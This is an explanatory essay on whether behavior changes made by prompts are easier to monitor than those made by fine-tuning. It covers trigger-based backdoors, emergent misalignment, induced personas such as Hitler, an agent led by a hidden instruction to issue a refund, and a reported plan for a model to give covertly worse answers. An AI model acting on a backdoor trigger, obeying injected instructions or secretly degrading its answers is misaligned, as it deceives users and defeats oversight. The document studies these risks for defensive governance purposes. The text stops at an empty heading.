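# Monitoring behavior changes made by prompts and by fine-tuning

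## Prompts, fine-tuning and the argument from visibility

A large language model is a program that receives text and returns text. Companies that build chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents on these models have two main ways to change how a model behaves. They can change the text it receives, for example by adding an instruction, or they can train it further, which alters the numbers inside the model that turn input into output.

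One argument in AI governance holds that behavior changes made by prompts are easier to oversee than those made by fine-tuning. According to this argument, a prompt can be read and filtered each time it has an effect, while a fine-tuned change is stored in numbers that nobody can read, so fine-tuning should have stricter rules. Parts of this argument appear in policy documents, technical papers and product manuals, usually one at a time. The complete version below is a reconstruction.

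### How a call works

A call is one request to a model, which takes an input and returns an output. The prompt is everything the model reads on that call. It usually contains the user's message and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from the company that runs the application. It may also contain worked examples or documents the application has fetched. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes these instructions as a stack in which the model's provider, the application's developer and the user each write a layer, and higher layers take priority over lower ones.

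The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on the Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the application resends the whole conversation with every new message. A customer sees one long chat, but it is a series of separate calls, each with a longer prompt than the last. The prompt can also include earlier assistant replies that the model never produced, because developers can write them themselves.

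In symbols, the model is a probability distribution over outputs:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

Here $x$ is the query, $c$ is the context (the rest of the prompt, such as the system prompt, examples and earlier messages), and $y$ is the output. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The notation uses a distribution because a model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same input can give different outputs. A shift in behavior is therefore a change in how likely certain outputs are over some range of queries, and one odd reply is not enough to establish it.

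A prompted shift replaces $c$ with another context $c'$ and leaves the weights alone, giving $p_\theta(y \mid c', x)$. It lasts as long as the application keeps sending $c'$. A fine-tuned shift changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ under the same context, giving $p_{\theta'}(y \mid c, x)$. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small dataset, and the base model is the model before that training. The weight difference is $\theta' - \theta$. Every later call to the fine-tuned model uses $\theta'$, whatever the context contains.

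A behavior added by fine-tuning does not necessarily appear on every call. It can depend on a trigger, a feature of the input that switches it on. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) gives the standard example of a backdoor, in which an attacker trains a model to abandon its safety constraints whenever a secret string appears in the prompt. Anyone who reads the prompt can see the string, but the rule that connects it to the behavior is in the weights.

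According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a customer fine-tunes a model by collecting examples, uploading them as a file, starting a training job and testing the result. The examples can be correct answers or pairs of a better and a worse answer. For reasoning models, the customer can instead supply a grader that scores the model's own answers. The guide lists as an advantage that a customer can put confidential data into the training file once and then leave it out of the prompts. This is a saving for the developer, but it makes an overseer's work harder because whatever the model learned from the data no longer appears in the calls.

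OpenAI is now closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, although their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Outside the large providers, people also fine-tune models whose weights anyone can download. Zhong and Raghunathan report that in July 2025 there were more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one such model, Llama-2 7B, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone.

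### The same change made both ways

Suppose a broadband company runs a support assistant and wants to sell its signal booster to customers who complain of a slow connection. A manager can add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to recommend the booster before any other fix when a customer reports slow internet. Or the company can leave the system prompt unchanged and fine-tune the model on a few hundred old support chats, with the agent's replies rewritten to recommend the booster.

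A customer then writes that her video calls keep freezing. Both versions of the assistant suggest the booster, perhaps in the same words. The log of the prompted call contains the sales instruction, while the log of the fine-tuned call contains a bland system prompt and her complaint.

Developers already build systems similar to the example. *ImpReSS* (2025) presents a system that adds product recommendations to support conversations, based on needs it infers from the customer's problem. Research on shopping and on brand preference also shows that prompts and fine-tuning can each produce similar commercial steering.

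*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments on prompted behavior, in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book from a large catalog. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Of the people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a model instructed to push the sponsored books. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to that model said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the model to hide its intent, the share who said they noticed bias fell to 14.6%, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell, to 40.7%.

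Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior without any such instruction. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) followed three openly documented models through their stages of training and measured how often each preferred the brand that language models tend to recommend over the brand that they name first (Brooks over Nike, for running shoes). The preference grew by 11 to 24 percentage points during direct preference optimization, a stage in which developers train a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Yet the pairs hardly mentioned the brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs for one model family and found the recommended brand in three of the better answers and one of the worse answers.

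Unlike the broadband company's case, Parikh's involves the developer's own general-purpose training, with no sign that anyone meant to favor a brand. The exact stage responsible is not certain, since the answers one of the three models actually gave changed only at a later stage, and all three pipelines come from one lab. Still, the models showed a commercial leaning that no instruction explains and that would have been hard to predict from reading the training data.

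### Monitorability

In the bookshop experiment, the steering was obvious to anyone who could read the model's instructions but nearly invisible to the shoppers. Whether a shift is visible therefore depends on who is observing and what they can access. Monitorability here means how reliably a given observer, with given access, can detect a behavior shift in time to act on it. Access might mean the logs of past calls, the ability to send test inputs, the training data or the weights. A provider, a business customer and an end user each have different access.

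Runtime verification, the field of computer science that checks programs while they run, has an older notion with the same structure. *Runtime Verification* (2026) defines monitorability jointly for a system, a property and an observing agent. The property is monitorable for that agent if, whatever the agent has observed so far, some possible further observations would let it know whether the property holds. A system can thus be monitorable for one agent but not for another who sees less of it.

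That definition gives a yes-or-no answer and relies on an exact mathematical description of the system, which nobody has for a large language model's behavior. For language models, monitorability has to be a matter of degree, measured by how many shifted cases a check catches, how soon it catches them, and how many unshifted cases it wrongly flags. Wrong flags matter because a useless filter that blocks every call would still catch every shift.

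### Four meanings of "visible"

People who call prompts visible may have any of four properties in mind. A prompt can have some of them and lack others.

A prompt is usually *present in the record*, meaning that its text exists somewhere an observer could look, because the application has to send it. There are exceptions. Anthropic offers a beta version of message threads, in which its servers keep the conversation and each later request carries only the new messages, although the model still reads the earlier text. Anthropic deletes a thread no more than an hour after its last use. The same interface is eligible for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store the text of calls afterwards.

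It may be *readable*, meaning that a person can read and understand it. A system prompt in plain English is readable, but Neumann and colleagues note that automatically generated prompts can be hard to interpret and may look unlike anything a person would write.

To recognize a prompt as harmful, a reader must understand its words and also foresee what they will make the model do. Kim, Berczi and Ududec filled prompts with biographical facts that were harmless individually but together pointed to a single figure, and the models began to answer as that figure. These prompts were fully legible, but content filters flagged only 3% of them, compared with 24–33% of prompts that gave an equivalent instruction directly.

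Finally, it may be *blockable in time*. An input filter checks the prompt and can stop or flag a call before the model produces anything. An auditor who reads the broadband company's logs a month later may find the sales instruction and understand it perfectly, but by then the customers have bought their boosters.

The same distinctions apply to weights. When a company publishes a fine-tuned model, the changed weights are present, since anyone can download them. They are not readable, because they are arrays of numbers and contain no sentence about boosters or anything else. The hard part is finding a behavior change made by fine-tuning. An overseer who finds one can block it by withdrawing the model or by putting an output monitor (a check on what the model writes or does) between the model and the user.

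### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument from visibility runs as follows.

1. Presence: a prompt that shifts behavior is in the input of every call it affects, while a fine-tuned shift is in the input of none.
2. Recognition: a reader of the input can tell what it will do.
3. Concealment: no comparable check finds a fine-tuned shift.
4. Equivalence: the effects of the two kinds of shift are otherwise the same.
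5. Justification: at equal effect, regulators and companies may treat the less detectable channel more strictly.

The conclusion is that rules for fine-tuning may be stricter than rules for prompting even where both would produce the same behavior.

The first four premises are empirical claims about how models and the checks on them work, so experiments can count for or against them. The fifth is a normative claim about what is fair or sensible to do given the facts, and measuring a model will not settle it.

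The premises have different origins. Neumann and colleagues find assumptions similar to the first two behind recent policy, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a United States executive order on AI in the federal government. Both documents treat system prompts as something officials can inspect and constrain. Neumann and colleagues question the assumption behind governing by prompt, which they describe as the belief that access to the instructions shows what a system is *intended* to do. This is weaker than premise 2, which is that a reader can tell what the input *will* do.

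As background for premise 3, Zhong and Raghunathan note that developers who publish a model's weights often keep the training data private, and that methods that look for suspicious patterns while a model handles ordinary inputs tend to miss a behavior that only a rare trigger brings out. They do not endorse the premise, since they go on to propose a check that works from the weights. Whether the premise holds depends on what counts as "comparable". Reading a prompt takes no special equipment, and a filter can do it on every call. A check on fine-tuning that needs the weights of both models, or a week of a specialist's time, might find the shift and still not be comparable for the observer in question.

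Premise 4 is included because, if fine-tuning did more damage than prompting, that would be a reason for stricter rules regardless of visibility. In experiments, the two have produced similar changes. In *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) got models to answer as Hitler both by fine-tuning on harmless facts about him and by listing such facts in the prompt, though they regard the prompted version as largely role-play.

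The argument is comparative, so its premises don't have to hold perfectly. Readers of prompts can miss some things, and checks on fine-tuned models can have some value, as long as reading prompts still works meaningfully better for the observer who has to enforce the rule. However, premises 1 and 2 depend on each other. If a prompt is present in every call but no one can recognize it for what it is, an overseer has a good record of the prompt but little warning of its effects.

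The argument moves from facts to rules in premise 5, which someone could reject while accepting the other four. The broadband customer has lost the same money whether the company changed its assistant with a prompt or by fine-tuning, and she might reasonably ask why the law should treat the two differently.

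## When a prompt and a fine-tune have the same effect

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "the same" means, because two assistants can get identical results on a test and still behave differently on untested inputs.

### Three strengths of equivalence

The weakest version of the claim is average-score equivalence, which means that the prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model get the same average score on a test set. For example, they might solve the same percentage of math problems, or a judge might consider the same percentage of their replies harmful.

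Distributional equivalence is much stronger. It requires both versions to give each possible output with the same probability on every query:

$$p_\theta(y \mid c', x) = p_{\theta'}(y \mid c, x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

Rare-input equivalence requires the prompted and fine-tuned versions to behave alike on unusual inputs, including those that contain a trigger. Distributional equivalence guarantees this because it covers all inputs, but equal average scores do not. Rare-input equivalence is a separate category because ordinary tests contain few rare inputs, and someone who wanted to hide a behavior would make it appear on such inputs.

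Suppose half of the broadband company's complaints about slow internet come from customers on wireless connections and half from customers on wired ones, which a signal booster can't help. One in 10,000 complaints of each kind mentions the telecoms regulator. The table shows the percentage of replies that recommend the booster.

| Complaint | Prompted version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless, no mention of the regulator | 60% | 90% |
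| Wired, no mention of the regulator | 60% | 30% |
| Mentions the regulator | 60% | 0% |
| All complaints | 60% | 59.994% |

The averages differ by 0.006 percentage points, which no realistic test would detect. Sorting the replies by connection type would soon show the gap between 90% and 30%. The regulator rule is harder to find. A random sample of 500 complaints has a 95% chance of containing none that mentions the regulator. Finding one would prove little, because the prompted version also leaves out the booster 40% of the time.

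The columns could equally be swapped, because a prompt can contain a conditional rule too. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* describes prompts that made models adopt a persona only when a question included certain tags.

A prompt and a fine-tune can produce nearly the same average score. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised a model's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 40.8% to 59.0%. The researchers then updated the model's weights to replace the phrase, and the updated model solved 59.1% of the problems without it. Adding the phrase back made little difference (58.4%), so the update apparently already provided the phrase's benefit. However, the average scores alone don't rule out that the prompted original and the updated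 model differ on as many as 82% of the problems, each solving ones the other gets wrong, though a difference that large is unlikely.

### Turning a prompt into a fine-tune

The most direct way to give a fine-tune the same effect as a prompt is context distillation, which trains a copy of the model without the prompt (the student) to imitate the model with the prompt (the teacher). A developer runs both on a set of queries and adjusts the student's weights until its predictions resemble the teacher's. According to *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), early versions of the method used one fixed context, such as a persona or a constitution (a written set of principles for the model).

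The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the teacher recommends the booster 90% of the time and the student 60%, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)$, or about 0.23. Training tries to make the average divergence over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as small as possible:

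$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid c', x) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid c, x)\big) \right]$$

*Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) describes this forward form of the objective as the common choice in earlier work. If the divergence reached zero for every possible query, the student would produce the same distribution of outputs as the prompted teacher.

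In practice the match is approximate, mainly because the average covers only the queries in $\mathcal{D}$. Other queries add nothing to the objective, so the student's behavior on them depends on how the training generalizes. It often generalizes well, but the objective does not guarantee it. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained their students for 50 steps of 128 examples each, or at most 6,400 different examples. A random sample of 6,400 complaints would have a 53% chance of containing none that mentions the regulator.

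Something similar happens within a single answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each depends on the ones before it. If all the training answers come from the teacher, then, as *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains, the student may later find itself partway through an answer that the teacher would rarely have begun, with no training on how to continue. Ye and colleagues deal with this by letting the student write the answers without the prompt. The prompted teacher then assigns its own probabilities to each next token, and training moves the student toward them. For an answer $y$ written by the student, the loss is

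$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c', x, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$.

The student's distribution comes first here, so this is the reverse divergence. The order matters for rare outputs. If the prompted teacher does something harmful in one answer in a thousand and the student never does, the forward divergence is infinite, but the reverse divergence is only about 0.001. A student trained with the reverse form can therefore lose some of the teacher's rare behavior with almost no increase in the divergence. Losing that behavior might be good, but the student would no longer match the prompted teacher.

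There is also a theoretical reason to expect a gap. *Learning without training* (2025) treats the effect of a context on a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, as an implicit change to the network's weights. In the paper's experiments, this implicit change and the change from fine-tuning on the same examples had similar directions and reduced the model's error in similar ways. But the implicit change differs for each query, while a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for every query.

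Ye and colleagues' results show how much the versions can differ. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of their system-prompt experiments.

| Model and task | No prompt | With prompt | Standard distillation | Ye and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety classification | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

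The distilled models outperformed the prompted models they were imitating, by almost 14 percentage points in the last row. The two methods were therefore not equivalent, although a developer would welcome the improvement. Ye and colleagues note that in parallel experiments with math problems and text-based games, the distilled model had also seen training problems that the prompted model had not. Distillation therefore passed on more than the effect of the prompt.

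Distillation can also affect unrelated abilities. A small Qwen model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 67.3 to 65.1 after standard distillation of advice about a navigation game. Ye and colleagues' method kept the score at 67.1.

In another of their experiments, a model with 8 billion weights wrote notes on solving math problems. Putting the notes in the prompts of smaller models could lower those models' accuracy, but distilling the notes into them raised it. The larger model was the teacher in the distillation, so some of the gain may have come from its greater ability and not from the notes.

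### The same persona by both routes

In context distillation, the developer wants the fine-tune to have the same effect as the prompt. Research on personas tests the two methods differently, by giving a model the same kind of data either as training examples or in its prompt. A persona is a consistent character that shows in a model's answers on many subjects.

The Hitler experiment in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* is one such test, adapted from earlier research on fine-tuning. Berczi and his coauthors wrote facts about Hitler, such as his birthplace, daily habits and favorite music, as questions and answers. They varied the number of facts in the prompt, then asked the model about its identity and about unrelated matters, putting each question to it in 20 separate conversations. A second model judged whether the replies matched Hitler's identity and scored their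 alignment, meaning how far they fitted ordinary human values, from 0 to 100.

Llama 3.3 70B changed suddenly as facts were added to the prompt, answering as Hitler about half the time with six facts and nearly always with 15. Its alignment score on five questions fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell only from about 91 to 74, because the persona made little difference to the answers to many of the added questions, particularly those about AI and society. The measured drop was 39 points or 17 depending on the choice of questions, so a single average is a poor basis for claiming that a prompt and a fine-tune have the same effect.

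GPT-4.1 was more resistant. It answered as Hitler at most about 90% of the time, and its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80. When the researchers instead fine-tuned it on 90 of the facts, it answered as Hitler 99% of the time after five passes through the data. But GPT-4.1 was more susceptible than Llama when the prompt contained material about the Terminator, the killer robot from the films. A single example produced evil replies in about 44% of cases, whereas Llama reached about 30% after 32 examples.

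The sudden switch also happens with personas other than Hitler. In their follow-up study, Kim and colleagues tested nine personas on thirteen models and found that models adopted the identity at least half the time once the prompt contained between three and ten facts.

Prompting failed with three other datasets for which fine-tuning had worked: German city names, Israeli dishes and bird names. Even with 90 examples in the prompt, the models showed essentially no change of persona. The bird names came from the 19th century, and a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) mentions that GPT-4.1, after fine-tuning on them, gave odd answers as though it were living in that century. The commenter passes on one possible explanation, which is that training may favor the simpler change, and "it is the 19th century" is simpler than "it is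 the 19th century, but only for birds". Berczi and his coauthors suggest that the examples in a prompt must point to a coherent character that was common in the model's original training data, and a list of cities does not point to anyone in particular.

These failures concern only examples in a prompt. A plain instruction to answer as if it were 1870 would presumably get 19th-century answers, but an overseer would recognize the instruction much more easily than a list of birds.

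It is also unclear whether prompted and fine-tuned personas are the same kind of thing. When a reader tried to repeat the Hitler experiment, Llama sometimes remarked that someone seemed to be piecing together a profile. Berczi replied that his team had seen this too. He explained that models usually infer that the user wants them to play a character and then work out which one, so his team regards prompted personas as largely role-play. He added that early experiments suggested fine-tuned personas are "realized" to a larger degree, meaning that the model is less clearly acting a part, but he did not claim to know where role-play ends.

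Prompted personas can fade as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes earlier work in which models followed a character from the system prompt less and less closely within a few turns of conversation, as they gave less weight to the prompt. A test made up of single questions would miss this.

### Where harmful behavior spreads

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, such as computer code with security flaws, sometimes produces broad harmful behavior, called emergent misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for a way to predict which questions would trigger it. They recorded the base model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output, for the training prompts and a set of test prompts. They then measured how far each test prompt's activations lay from the training average. After fine-tuning the model, they had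 another model rate its replies for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

The replies became less harmful as the distance increased. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to +1 (the same order), averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. The calculation used averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so distance is probably a weaker guide to how harmful any single reply is.

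Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with prompting on four models. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code. They also tested the unmodified model with a system prompt telling it to be evil and, separately, with eight examples of evil answers in its prompt. The table shows the correlation between distance and harmfulness, and its last column gives the average harmfulness score.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B | Average correlation | Average harmfulness |
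|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.856 | −0.644 | −0.645 | −0.836 | −0.745 | 27.7 |
| Evil system prompt | −0.079 | −0.280 | −0.663 | +0.693 | −0.082 | 49.9 |
| Eight evil examples | +0.228 | −0.005 | +0.773 | +0.720 | +0.429 | 17.5 |

They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from the adoption of a generally evil persona. The averages fit that conclusion, since only fine-tuning gives a strong negative correlation overall. However, the trend under the evil system prompt was inconsistent across models. On Olmo, the correlation was as strong as with fine-tuning, and on Gemma it was strong in the opposite direction.

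The comparison is also uneven because distance is measured from the insecure code, which only the fine-tuned models had seen. An instruction to be evil applies equally to every subject, and the eight examples were answers to general questions unrelated to code. A closer test would put the insecure code in the prompt and check whether harm decreased with distance from it. The experiment shows that a general instruction and a narrow fine-tune spread harm in different patterns, but not whether the difference comes from the content or from using a prompt rather than fine-tuning.

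Even two fine-tuned models with the same score on the training topic can behave differently on other topics. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe advice about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice about others, such as home repairs. When training could change all of a model's layers, the rate on the training subject predicted the rate on other subjects well, and the relationship was roughly the same across the models. When the researchers trained only the last three layers, the models could still learn to give unsafe medical advice but gave less unsafe advice on other subjects. In 48 of 50 comparisons, the rate on other subjects rose less steeply with the rate on the training subject when they trained the last three layers than when they trained the first three. Excessive flattery,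 by contrast, spread readily whichever layers the researchers trained.

The prompts used during fine-tuning also affect where a learned behavior appears. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites work in which a behavior learned under one prompt also appeared in other contexts, and work in which describing an unwanted trait in the training prompts made it less common elsewhere. A developer can therefore produce several fine-tuned versions that match the effect of a given prompt on one subject but differ on the rest.

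### What happens inside the model

If a prompt and a fine-tune produce the same answers on a test by different internal means, their answers may well diverge on other inputs. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, studied this with a task that has only 10,000 possible inputs, so they could test every one. The model receives two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and must answer "Baz" or "Rud", depending on which side of a hidden straight line the pair falls. Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples of each answer, either in its prompt or as training data.

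Accuracy improved at about the same speed with prompting and fine-tuning and reached similar levels, but the errors differed. The prompted model relied more on which of the two numbers was larger, and with few examples it tended to give an example's answer to other pairs that shared a number with it. The fine-tuned model was more confident. When the examples in the prompt alternated strictly between the two answers, the prompted model gave the same answer to every query, regardless of the numbers. A test with examples in random order would not have revealed this.

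The activations also differed. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, they had collapsed into two clusters, one for each answer, while the prompted model's activations kept more detail about the individual inputs. The collapse was milder with a form of fine-tuning that changes fewer parameters. The researchers caution that the task is artificial and the models are medium-sized. They also note that they have not shown that the internal differences cause the different errors.

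*IA2* (2025) reports that fine-tuning works better when the model's activations are also aligned with those it has when learning from examples in the prompt. This hints that ordinary fine-tuning leads to different activations, since the alignment would otherwise add little.

For personas, prompts and fine-tuning do not produce clearly separate results. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses four methods to give models 15 historical personas, including Darwin: system prompts, biographical facts in the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, and a more intensive procedure called Open Character Training. It also examines models with emergent misalignment.

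Llama 3.3 70B gave the right identity in 100% of answers with the system prompts and 98.4% with fine-tuning, so the two methods were practically equivalent on that measure. But when a judge rated how well the answers to open-ended questions fitted the character, the prompted models averaged 59 out of 100 and the fine-tuned models averaged 87.

Sturgeon and colleagues then used truth probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. They tested false claims that the characters would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". Neither prompting nor fine-tuning on 300 answers made the models represent these claims as much more true. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, the fine-tuning raised the claims' scores by only 0.05, and Open Character Training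 raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment had a larger effect, 0.28, on false claims that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them.

The models' behavior under questioning was broadly consistent with this. After asserting one of the character's false beliefs, the lightly fine-tuned model stood by it 14% of the time when challenged. A model given Open Character Training did so 62% of the time, and models with emergent misalignment defended 56% of the false claims in a separate test. In these experiments, light fine-tuning was more like prompting than like deeper kinds of training, which gives little support to Berczi's suggestion that fine-tuned personas are generally more "realized".

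The results do not isolate what the weights contributed, because the models that Sturgeon and colleagues had fine-tuned on a character also received that character's system prompt during the tests. It is also unclear what truth probes measure. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might pick up how plausible or coherent a statement is, rather than whether it is true. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) cites a finding by Lampinen and colleagues that the pattern separating true from false in a model's activations depends on the persona. That finding is hard to reconcile with probe readings that barely change when a model plays Darwin.

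### How far premise 4 holds

Evidence suggests that a prompt and a fine-tune can produce the same average score for some behaviors in some models. It also suggests that their responses are distributed differently, even on a task as simple as sorting pairs of numbers and even when developers train the fine-tuned version to imitate the prompted one. Researchers have largely not tested whether the two versions behave the same way on rare inputs. Berczi and his coauthors used both prompting and fine-tuning to produce personas that depended on a trigger, but they did not run a matched comparison. Researchers could test this directly by writing a system prompt with a conditional rule, such as one to stop selling when a customer mentions the regulator, distilling it into the weights, and comparing the two versions on several hundred queries that contain the trigger.

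Premise 4 can therefore be relied on only for a particular pair of versions, and only on the inputs where someone has compared them. A prompt can also do more harm than fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the evil system prompt produced nearly twice as much harm on average as fine-tuning on insecure code. Anyone who wants stricter rules for fine-tuning because its effects are worse would have to show this for the behavior in question. Otherwise, the case for those rules has to rest on visibility.

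## Being present in the input of every call

Premise 1 is strongest when the weights stay fixed. If the same weights produce two different distributions of outputs, the prompts must differ, because $p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$ depends only on the weights and the prompt. If the broadband company's assistant starts pushing the signal booster on a Tuesday, using the same model as on Monday, the cause must be a difference between Monday's prompts and Tuesday's.

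This reasoning assumes that nothing else in the system changed. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents (programs that let a model edit files and run commands), reports that some rules of behavior are moving out of the prompt and into software settings. In OpenAI's Codex, for example, a setting now controls how the agent commits changes to a project. A log of the prompts will show evidence of a setting only if the setting works by inserting text into them.

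Anthropic once planned a change that would also have been missing from users' logs, even if they had saved every prompt. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company intended Claude Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. After heavy criticism, Anthropic decided to pass such requests openly to a weaker model instead.

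### Replaying a call

To replay a call, an investigator sends the logged prompt to the same model again. The reply may differ even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting that makes the model always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round each sum, so a different order can give a slightly different total and occasionally a different word. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of that work, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different replies. Once the calculations no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

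Replaying a call exactly therefore requires more than the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what else a log should contain, including the model version, the template that assembles the prompt, the software and hardware, the other requests in the batch and the state of the random-number generator. Even a log with all of this does not guarantee an identical reply.

However, overseers rarely need identical wording. They usually only need to know whether the behavior is as common as before, which repeated replays can show. *DiFR* (2025), on checking a provider's outputs by rerunning the model, likewise predicts that statistical comparison will remain necessary wherever hardware and software vary. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) instead takes the approach of storing the model's replies and reading them back during a replay. This reconstructs exactly what happened, but finding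 out what an altered prompt would have done requires running the model again.

### Deleting text to find the cause

Comparing two prompts often turns up many differences, and an investigator can find out which one matters by removing them one at a time. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) calls this leave-one-out attribution. If the context consists of pieces $c_1, \ldots, c_k$, the score of piece $i$ for a reply $y$ is

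$$s_i = \log p_\theta(y \mid c, x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid c \setminus c_i, x)$$

where $c \setminus c_i$ is the context without that piece. If a reply has a probability of 0.6 with the sales instruction and 0.06 without it, the instruction scores $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. A piece that makes no difference scores zero.

Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities, but an investigator can count how often the answer changes instead. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a prompt about two people working on a 360-piece puzzle, one placing four pieces a minute and the other two. The prompt asks how many hours they need and tells the model to give a smaller number than the calculated one. The model gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs. Without the requirement to convert to hours, it usually answered 60. Someone reading the prompt would probably have suspected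 that the odd request for a smaller number affected the answer, but the model did not follow it.

xAI used deletion tests on a live product in July 2025, after its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on July 7 had brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) reproduces the three it identified. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, one told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and one told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. Only the first looks risky by itself. xAI's statement gives no figures for how much each line contributed, so outsiders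 cannot check the diagnosis.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The prompt was useful for finding the cause, but its presence in every call had not prevented the harm.

Deletion tests can mislead when pieces of the prompt overlap. If the system prompt and a product sheet both tell the assistant to recommend the booster first, deleting either one leaves the other in place. Both then score close to zero, even though together they cause the behavior. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this as a structural failure of methods that score each piece separately. The opposite error occurs when the behavior requires both pieces. Deleting either one then removes the whole effect, so each appears fully responsible.

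One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a piece over all combinations of the others. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tested it on a simulated failure that required two bad steps. The method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91. An exact calculation requires many runs, since even 20 pieces have more than a million combinations, so Shah estimates the values from a sample. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* presents a more efficient way to compute leave-one-out scores, in which the number of runs depends on the required accuracy and not on the prompt's length. This method would still give duplicated instructions a score near zero.

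Agents are harder to investigate because they take many steps. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The cause is the decision, one step before the harmful action. Shah notes that the best language models, given transcripts of failed runs, correctly identify the step at fault only about 14% of the time on a standard benchmark. His tool reruns the agent many times from each step to find the last point at which a new decision would still change the outcome. It found the right step in simulated cases with a known answer, but he has not shown that it works when the agent's own tools have real effects, such as moving money.

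A deletion test can also suggest that the cause is not in the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) treats a small deletion effect as a sign that the model already had the information in its weights. If the assistant still recommends the booster after an investigator removes everything except the customer's question, the weights are the likely source, though the test would not show what else they contain.

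### Undoing a change

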